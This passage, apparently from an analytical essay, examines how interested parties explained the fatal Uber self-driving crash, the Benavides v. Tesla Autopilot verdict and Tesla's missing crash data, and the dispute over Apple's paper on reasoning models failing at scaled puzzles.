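IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* was more careful, warning that any conclusion was speculative without more data. It noted that the police and most news outlets had given the speed limit as 35 mph, although a photograph showed a 45 mph sign a mile before the site. The limit was in fact 45 mph.

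### What the car's records contained

Uber's software sorted the objects around the car into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal for its type (a vehicle in a lane normally continues along it). Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded that object's previous positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It had no preset goal of crossing the road for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

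The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. This is the sequence that the NTSB reconstructed:

| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 350 feet | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 325 feet | Detected her by lidar and classed her as "other", so stationary |
| 4.2 | 260 feet | Classed her as a vehicle, with no past positions, so stationary |
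| 3.9 | 243 feet | Predicted that this "vehicle" would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 235 to 165 feet | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 160 feet | Classed her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 90 feet | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 75 feet | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay |
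| 0.2 | 12 feet | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds. The other distances follow from the car's recorded speed, which was between 43 and 45 mph (about 65 feet per second) until the last second or so.

Uber added the delay deliberately because it worried that its unfinished software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and never just to soften the impact. Uber also capped automatic braking at 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), although police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g on that road.

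From 43 mph, a car needs about 87 feet to stop at 0.71 g, the hardest braking Uber permitted, and about 68 feet at 0.92 g, which is full braking. With about 75 feet left, only full braking could have stopped the car, and only if it had started almost instantly. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching 0.71 g took 1.4 seconds. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, instead of 39 mph. Four seconds before impact, gentle braking at about 0.27 g would have been enough. The delay in braking made the crash worse, but the software had already used up most of the available time by failing to predict where she was going.

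The car slowed slightly before the crash, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. Someone with only the speed data might have mistaken this for a reaction to Herzberg.

The operator said she had been attending to the tablet on which operators reported problems with the software. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Records from a video service showed her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. A camera in the car showed that she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, including from six seconds to about one second before impact.

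### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB had published an outline of these events in May 2018, with slightly different timings and no finding of cause (Fortune, 2018). In its final report, it concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators weakly, and doing too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

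Uber's testing division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. It rarely used the cameras in its cars to check on operators. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, while other companies such as General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to account for them. Its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

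The crash had many causes, in the sense that it would probably not have happened if the operator had been attentive, if the software had kept Herzberg's previous positions, or if Herzberg had used a crosswalk. The NTSB's statement of probable cause puts the operator's inattention first. The software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path appears in a separate list of findings. An interested party can therefore describe the crash as human error by quoting only the probable cause, or as a software failure by quoting only that finding. Either description would be accurate but incomplete.

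### How the chief's and suppliers' statements held up

Moir was wrong about how hard the crash was to avoid. The video made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothes stood by the road with a bicycle while another officer drove towards her in the same car. The driver reported seeing her from 637 feet away. But the driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test does not show when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg.

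A driver needed far less distance than that. The NTSB assumed that, because of a bend in the road, an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the car reached the straight section, 243 feet away. Such a driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That estimate seems cautious, because the car would still have had about 120 feet left and needed only about 70. In June 2018, Moir's own department called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Somerville, 2018, *Uber driver was watching video just before fatal self-driving crash*). According to Courthouse News, the police meant that an attentive operator could have prevented it.

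Moir had less obvious reason to protect Uber than a supplier had to protect itself. But she relied on an operator who had a strong reason to say the crash was unavoidable, and on a video that was genuine but misleading. An explanation from someone without a large stake can still depend on evidence from an interested party.

Later evidence supported Velodyne's statement. The company's lidar detected Herzberg at about 325 feet, close to the unit's range, which the NTSB gives as just over 328 feet, and the car reported no sensor failures. At the time, readers knew only the general causal claim that a working lidar could detect her. They could not rule out that this unit had been broken or switched off, as Thoma Hall said.

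Aptiv was also right that Uber had disabled the Volvo system, but that did not show whether the system would have helped. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slowing car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research in Britain then drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. Aptiv's defence of its own product had drawn attention to a safeguard that might have prevented the crash.

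The NTSB reported no test of Waymo's software, so Krafcik's claim is as uncertain as before. One independent blogger guessed better than most. In *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, the blogger recalls listing four leading possibilities soon after the crash and expecting only one to be true. Two proved true, because the software had mistaken Herzberg for a bicycle and the car had needed to stop but could not apply the brakes. The blogger had not suspected that Uber had blocked hard braking on purpose.

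### Why Mobileye's demonstration did not identify the cause

Shashua was partly right, since Uber's software did have trouble classifying Herzberg. But his experiment tested detection, and Uber's system had detected her 4.6 seconds earlier than Mobileye's software did in the video. Mobileye's software detected her one second before impact, when the car was about 60 feet away and couldn't have stopped in time even with full braking. As Shashua pointed out, the software would probably have done better with a real camera than with a recording of a television screen, so the experiment doesn't measure how good Mobileye's product was.

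The experiment could not have located Uber's fault because it involved no part of Uber's system. Mobileye's software would have detected Herzberg in the video whether Uber's sensors had missed her or had detected her and the fault lay in the later steps. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is therefore 1, which means the result favors neither.

A counterfactual test would have replaced Uber's detection software with Mobileye's and left the path prediction and braking rules unchanged. If Mobileye's software had detected Herzberg only one second before impact, Uber's rules would still have suppressed braking.

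A single video also can't show how often the software detects people who are not there. Such false alarms mattered here because Uber had introduced the delay to avoid braking for them. Mobileye's display marked its detection as low confidence, which Shashua blamed on the poor picture. Comparing the two companies' software would require running both on many scenes, with and without pedestrians, and counting the misses and false alarms.

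Tests of the Volvo system later gave better support to Mobileye's broader argument that established driver-assistance technology was valuable. Those tests used the whole system, including the brakes, in the conditions of the crash.

### Uber's claim about its revised software

Uber later ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that the new version would have correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 290 feet away, and started braking with more than four seconds left. Braking that early would have prevented the crash.

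This experiment is better than Mobileye's because it ran the successor to the failed software on data from the car. It also supports the NTSB's account of what went wrong. The old system had already detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so the improvement must have come from what the new software did after detecting her.

But Uber had changed many things at once. The new version kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual document from the same investigation, notes that the new version also included other changes. The simulation therefore can't show which change made the difference. To find out, Uber could have added the changes to the old software one at a time and run each version on the same data. It could also have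 run the unchanged software to check that the simulation reproduced the original failure.

Uber's engineers also knew about this crash when they revised the software, so the new version would probably handle it correctly. That is little evidence of how it would handle other situations. Tests with a person walking faster, crossing from the other side or pushing a shopping cart would have been more informative. Uber said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the crash happened on a 45 mph road.

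Uber made this claim to reassure people that its cars were now safer, but it could do so only by conceding that different software would have saved Herzberg. The concession deserves more trust than the reassurance because it went against Uber's interest.

### Interested parties inside the investigation

Uber gave the NTSB the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The agency could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but it had no similar second source for the software's classifications and predictions, on which much of its account depends.

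The NTSB routinely invites companies and other organizations to join its investigations and contribute facts and technical expertise, under what it calls the party system. NTSB's *The Party System* gives a practical reason: the agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. Apart from the Federal Aviation Administration, which joins aviation investigations automatically, no organization has a right to take part. The parties in the Tempe case were two Volvo companies, Uber and Arizona's transportation department. An NTSB investigator chaired the group that studied the car's automation, and the other members were a senior employee from Uber and one from Volvo.

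Several rules limit how parties can use their position. The regulation, as published by FindLaw, says a party's representative may not hold a legal job or represent claimants or insurers, and a party that breaks this rule can lose its place in the investigation. Representatives sign an NTSB form certifying that they are not there to prepare for litigation. Guidance from the NTSB (2024) keeps the parties' lawyers and press officers out of the daily progress meetings. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets parties submit proposed findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members decide the probable cause.

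Federal law keeps every part of an NTSB accident report out of lawsuits for damages, so a company can help investigators without fearing that a jury will hear their conclusions. But facts that come out in an investigation can still reach a court by other routes. The rule also means that a jury may never hear the most thorough account of what happened and has to rely on the parties' experts instead.

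### Criticisms of the party system, and replies

The obvious objection to NTSB investigations is that the companies with the most to lose help to investigate the cause. Salon raised it in 1999 about airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and reported that the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, had commissioned RAND to study the problem. In 2007 the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* described concerns that companies were also lobbying officials over the wording of findings. An aviation-law blog, in *INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT?* (2016), compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse and blamed it for the NTSB's supposed habit of attributing crashes to pilot error. But the blog is partisan, and pilot error might simply be a common cause of crashes.

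According to Salon, defenders of the system replied that everyone in it has a conflict of interest, presumably meaning that the parties monitor one another. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances "despite inherent conflicts of interest", and recommended strengthening it.

The Tempe investigation gives some support to both sides. The NTSB strongly criticised Uber and Arizona's transportation department, although both were parties to the investigation. But it attributed the probable cause to the operator, who was not a party. A critic could compare this to blaming a plane crash on pilot error. The evidence against her was strong, however, and the police obtained the streaming records from the content providers, so the finding did not depend on Uber's word.

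Interested parties can be relied on to check each other's explanations only if their interests conflict, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Uber's and Volvo's interests conflicted only in part. Volvo wanted to show that its brakes would have worked, but both companies had reason to present switching them off as a technical necessity, since Uber had made that decision and Volvo had given Uber the means to carry it out. Uber had also agreed, four months before the crash, to buy 24,000 Volvos. The companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. By December 2018 they had solved both problems with further engineering, so the incompatibility had been fixable. The NTSB reported the companies' reasons but still criticised Uber for removing the safeguard without fully replacing it.

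The Congressional Research Service mentioned one alternative, relying more on government laboratories and universities. These institutions could have repeated the braking tests and checked Volvo's simulation, but they would still have needed Uber's engineers to explain how the software worked. A similar body for AI would depend on developers' engineers in the same way.

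## Benavides v. Tesla: crash data and opposing experts

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators the data they needed to reconstruct what its software had done. Tesla told the family of Naibel Benavides Leon, who died in a 2019 crash involving a Tesla in Florida, that it did not have the most important data. That was wrong, and the family's experts recovered the data five and a half years after the crash. By the 2025 trial, both sides had the same record but still disagreed about the cause.

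### The crash and the two explanations

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a poorly lit two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers within the lane and controls the speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. It would go no faster than 45 mph there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out these facts.

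Tesla blamed McGee alone. He told the police that he had looked down for his phone and run the stop sign. He drove the road regularly and would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in existence would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'"

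Angulo and the Benavides family agreed that McGee had been careless, but argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged his carelessness and failed to protect others from it. Tesla's manual described automatic steering as suitable only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on Card Sound Road. The car monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel. After repeated warnings, it switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout", but McGee could restore it by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

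The plaintiffs also said that the car should have warned McGee or braked, and that Tesla's marketing, starting with the name Autopilot, led drivers to expect too much. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). But there was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's best-known commercial or relied on the promises of its chief executive, Elon Musk.

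Tesla replied that more than 70 car models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted it to certain roads. This is a better argument about blame than about cause, because a restriction that nearly every carmaker left out could still have prevented the crash. The NTSB had already recommended such restrictions in 2017.

McGee's distraction and Autopilot's design could both have caused the crash, so Tesla's defense depended on McGee being the only legal cause. The plaintiffs needed Autopilot to be a legal cause, even if McGee was another. In June 2025, Judge Bloom ruled that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed the claims that this particular car had a manufacturing fault and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it, and sent the claims about Autopilot's design and warnings to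 the jury.

### The snapshot that Tesla said it did not have

After a crash, a Tesla packs video, sensor readings and other data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. McGee's car did this within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025), whose account is hostile to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

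About two months later, the lead police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla said it searched its index for the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already handed over.

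That August, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their forensic engineer, Alan Moore, worked with a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. The hacker says that Tesla suggested switching on the unit to see what was on it. He objected because starting it could trigger updates that would overwrite the snapshot. In October he opened a forensic copy of the unit's contents and, within minutes, found the crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had possessed the snapshot all along.

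Tesla called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer Joel Smith told reporters that the company had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs called it a deliberate cover-up and asked the judge to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. Judge Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had acted intentionally. She ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data.

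A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. Yet Tesla says it had the data throughout, and that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that nothing relevant had been deleted. Both accounts could be true if someone deleted the packed file after Tesla's system had unpacked its contents onto other servers, but this is only a guess.

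### What the recovered data showed

The plaintiffs' team used the snapshot to make a video of what the car had detected. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, but it gave no audible warning and never applied the emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision, and no reason for the shutoff was recorded.

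At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. On a rough calculation, hard braking at 0.9 g would have stopped it in about 143 feet, so automatic braking could have prevented the crash only if it had begun almost at once. A warning at that point would have helped much less, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had about 34 feet left for braking and would still have hit the Tahoe at about 54 mph. The plaintiffs also claimed that radar data showed the car had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. If so, a warning could have come early enough for McGee to stop.

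Tesla replied that the car could detect something without being able to brake for it. It said the detections came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to gather data for future features and could not brake or steer. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking. The snapshot therefore proved that the car had detected the danger and not acted on it, but not that any carmaker could have made it act safely.

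Smith told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" the data because it proved that McGee had time to react. The data supports him on that point and the plaintiffs on the lack of a warning. It cannot show whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had been steering the car himself.

### How the judge screened the experts

Judge Bloom applied Rule 702 and *Daubert* to experts on both sides. Moore argued that Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. McGee had a strikeout earlier on that drive, so under that rule Autopilot would have been off when he reached the intersection, unless the threat of losing it had made him more careful. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts. The judge found the objection persuasive but left it to the jury. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a similar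 policy.

Moore's next step was harder to support. He conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Moore had not measured whether people steering by hand avoid looking at the floor for long, though this is plausible because the car would drift out of its lane. His "empirical study" of how suspensions affect drivers consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. The judge agreed with Tesla that this was hardly an empirical study but allowed Moore to rely on the conversations as experience.

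She excluded two of his opinions. He said Tesla had trained its customers too little but didn't explain what training would have helped, and he said it was risky to sell a car with "beta" software but didn't explain why. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, could testify about training because she gave reasons. Cummings also cited a Tesla survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. But McGee testified that he knew it could not, although he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

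Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested a Mercedes-Benz, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. The judge excluded his first set of tests, in which the cars approached a target from behind in daylight at 25 mph. She admitted his later tests, in which they approached the side of a parked vehicle at night at about 60 mph.

Those tests also had limits. Harrington did not test a Model S, and he left the cars' driver-assistance features off, which matched Tesla's claim that McGee had overridden Autopilot. The plaintiffs said the relevant features were still working. Running the tests with the features both on and off would have shown whether the disagreement mattered. The tests also could not show whether restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have prevented the crash, since without Autopilot, McGee might have watched the road and braked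 himself.

Tesla complained that the judge had treated gaps in the experts' reasoning as questions of weight rather than admissibility, which the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop. The complaint has some merit for Moore's views on McGee's behavior, but Tesla's own evidence on Autopilot's effects had a similar weakness. A company representative testified that Teslas had fewer reported crashes with Autopilot on than with it off. Drivers probably use Autopilot more on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so the comparison is confounded by road type.

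The plaintiffs also wanted to tell the jury about many other Tesla crashes. According to WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case from the defense side, the judge excluded most of them and allowed a small number that were similar enough. Tesla still argued after the trial that some of those were too different. Similar crashes are evidence of general causation and of what Tesla knew, but not of why McGee crashed. A list of crashes also doesn't give a failure rate without the number of safe trips.

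### The verdict, and what it does not decide

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla owed its share of the losses, about $42.6 million, plus the punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled separately.

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reported that Tesla intended to appeal and had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. As of early December 2026, there appears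 to be no public report of a decision on appeal.

The 33% is the share of fault the jury assigned to Tesla, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. If the crash required both McGee's distraction and a flaw in Autopilot, removing either would have prevented it, and no percentage could divide the physical cause between them. The jury also did not have to choose one technical explanation. Tesla pointed out in its motion that the verdict does not show whether the jury objected to the roads where Autopilot could be used, the driver monitoring, the braking or the warnings.

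Florida's legal test for a defect also differs from an engineer's. Plaintiffs can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proving that a safer design existed. An engineer could accept Harrington's results and still think the verdict was legally correct.

The award also depended on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most states a driver found 67% at fault would have collected nothing. McGee would therefore usually have recovered nothing from Tesla for his own injuries, even with the same data and division of fault.

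The explanations of the verdict also come partly from interested parties. In its motion, Tesla blamed the verdict on the evidence about the missing data and quoted Cummings telling the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two specialists who had not worked on the case, Philip Koopman and Mike Nelson, instead emphasized Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads, weak driver monitoring and aggressive marketing. None of these explanations comes from a juror. If the data dispute did sway the jurors, their verdict is weaker evidence that the design was at fault.

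### The trial that Tesla won in 2023

Two years earlier, a California jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a freeway in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. Two surviving passengers sued, saying a manufacturing defect had made Autopilot turn the wheel sharply. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on. Both sides reasoned by elimination in their closing arguments, according to *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (Nayak, 2023). The passengers' lawyer said that no driver could have made the car swerve like that, and Tesla's lawyer said that only a person in the car could have.

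The 2023 California verdict and the 2025 Benavides verdict are compatible. In Benavides, the parties agreed that Autopilot had been on to some degree, and the plaintiffs objected to how Tesla had designed it. In California, the passengers had to prove that one car had malfunctioned, and the parties disagreed about whether Autopilot had been running at all. It would be a mistake for a company to cite the 2023 verdict, or a critic the 2025 one, as proof of how safe Autopilot is.

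### What to infer from missing data

Suppose that a reader, before seeing the snapshot, thought it equally likely to help or hurt Tesla. Suppose also that Tesla's searches fail by honest mistake 20% of the time, whatever the data contains, and that when the data is damaging, Tesla hides it in another 20% of cases. Tesla's failure to produce the snapshot would then have a likelihood ratio of 40/20, or 2, and raise the probability that the data was damaging from 50% to 67%. If honest mistakes happened only 2% of the time, the ratio would be 22/2, or 11, and the probability would rise to 92%. So the first thing to find out is how often such searches fail. Tesla said it had produced similar data in other lawsuits, which suggests that its searches could succeed but doesn't give a failure rate.

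Tesla had some good arguments that it had made a mistake rather than hidden the data. The data supported its claim that McGee was inattentive, and the police still had the car's computers, so hiding the server copy would have been risky. One failed search could also explain several later denials, so a critic should not count each denial as fresh evidence of deceit. But the snapshot also contained evidence that hurt Tesla, and a failed search in 2023 cannot explain the technician's testimony about what he did in 2019. Smith did not say the data helped Tesla until the plaintiffs had found it, when he had every reason to say so.

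The inference also loses most of its value once the data is available, and after October 2024 anyone in the case could examine it. Tesla made a similar legal argument, that its conduct after the crash could not make a 2019 design defective. I think this is right about what caused the crash. Hiding the snapshot would suggest that someone at Tesla thought it looked bad, but a recording can look bad to a jury without revealing a defect.

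The episode is still a good reason to distrust Tesla's statements about what its records contain. Tesla told a court that it did not have data it had, and such a statement is equally unreliable whether the cause is carelessness or dishonesty. An outsider who hears "we searched and found nothing" should ask what the company searched and whether anyone else can check.

A finding of deliberate concealment would change more. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that in October 2025, a judge in a different Florida case found that Tesla had acted willfully or with deliberate disregard of orders to hand over documents. That ruling makes deliberate withholding in Benavides somewhat more plausible, but it concerned other documents and does not prove what happened to this snapshot.

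Courts can punish the loss of evidence severely. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a case in which AllRide, a self-driving company, left an automatic deletion setting on and destroyed emails across the company. The judge entered a default against it, so it lost without a trial on the facts. Such a penalty does not establish what happened in the underlying dispute.

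The Benavides family could check Tesla's claim only because a second copy of the data had survived outside the company's control. Koopman advises people in serious Tesla crashes to let nobody touch the car's computer, and Nelson advises them to stop their insurer from selling the wreck. These steps may no longer be enough, because the hacker who found the snapshot says Tesla has since tightened its controls and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

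## Apple's 2025 paper on why reasoning models fail, and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published an explanation of why other companies' AI models fail at hard puzzles. The paper included the puzzles and instructions, so outsiders could check the explanation, and they found a serious mistake within days. By contrast, the Benavides family had waited years for the data they needed to check Tesla's account.

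In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The Apple researchers ran the models they were criticising, whereas Mobileye had only run its own software on a video of Uber's crash.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

The researchers wanted puzzles that they could make bigger without changing the rules. They chose four:

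- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one
- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers on a one-dimensional board by sliding and jumping
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there
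- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern

Apple's researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller model derived from it, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. For comparison, they tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek's model that answer without first writing out long reasoning. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

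The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored close to zero on the largest. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most of them failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

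Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Their best evidence was that the models did no better at Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when they were given a method for solving the puzzle. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) reported that the models relied on pattern matching instead of genuine reasoning, a possibility that Shojaee and colleagues had raised only as a question.

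The experiment established that these models fail when the puzzles get bigger. Why they fail is a separate question, because a bigger puzzle also needs a longer answer, offers more chances to make a mistake, and, if it is a river-crossing puzzle, may be impossible to solve without a larger boat.

### How a long answer can look like failed reasoning

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Opus and Lawsen blamed the test, arguing mainly that the models had run out of room to write their answers. "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

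To move a stack of N disks, you move the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2^N − 1. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek's models 64,000 tokens per attempt. At the reply's estimate of five tokens per move, writing the solution out once takes this much of the allowance:

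| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 635 | 1% |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 32% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 64% |
| 14 | 16,383 | 81,915 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 256% |

With 15 disks, even a perfect reasoner would score zero because its answer would exceed the output limit, so a zero is equally likely whether a model reasons well or badly. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes up about 2% of the limit. Even a model that wrote out ten complete attempts in its working would have stayed well under it.

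Opus and Lawsen calculated that the models' token limits allowed solutions for at most seven or eight disks. Their formula squared the number of moves, as though a model had to reprint the whole list after every move, but Apple had asked for the complete list only with each attempted solution. By that formula, an eight-disk answer would need about 325,000 tokens, yet R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles within 64,000. Opus and Lawsen also miscalculated the limits, which under their formula are six disks for Claude and R1 and seven for o3-mini.

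The reply's better argument was a small experiment in which several models wrote a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing every move themselves. The reply reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though according to a footnote there were too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently knew the method, which is compatible with Apple's finding that they could not carry it out even when they were given it.

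The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots have. Apple's researchers compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher wants to know what they understand. But writing out the 255 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks also tests patience and bookkeeping. Even Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models who welcomed Apple's paper, acknowledged in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

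### The author's account of the reply

Lawsen later wrote that he had intended the reply as "obvious satire" of researchers who let AI models write their papers, and that he had not checked Claude's output. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that he corrected errors in a later version but kept the main criticisms. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes him on why the joke failed. Lawsen realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive serious submissions of about that quality.

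In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the reply "an error-ridden joke" and said Apple's paper still looked basically correct. The reply did contain errors, but its point about River Crossing was correct.

### The river that nobody could cross

Under Apple's rules, a boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across. Apple used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so the puzzles with six or more were impossible, but it still counted each failure against the models. The reply objected that models got zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, though it gave no example of a model doing so.

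Apple's program could check whether each move was legal, but not whether a puzzle had a solution. With six pairs, there are only 8,192 ways to place 12 people and a boat on two banks, so a simple search on an ordinary computer would have shown that the puzzle was impossible before Apple tested any models on it.

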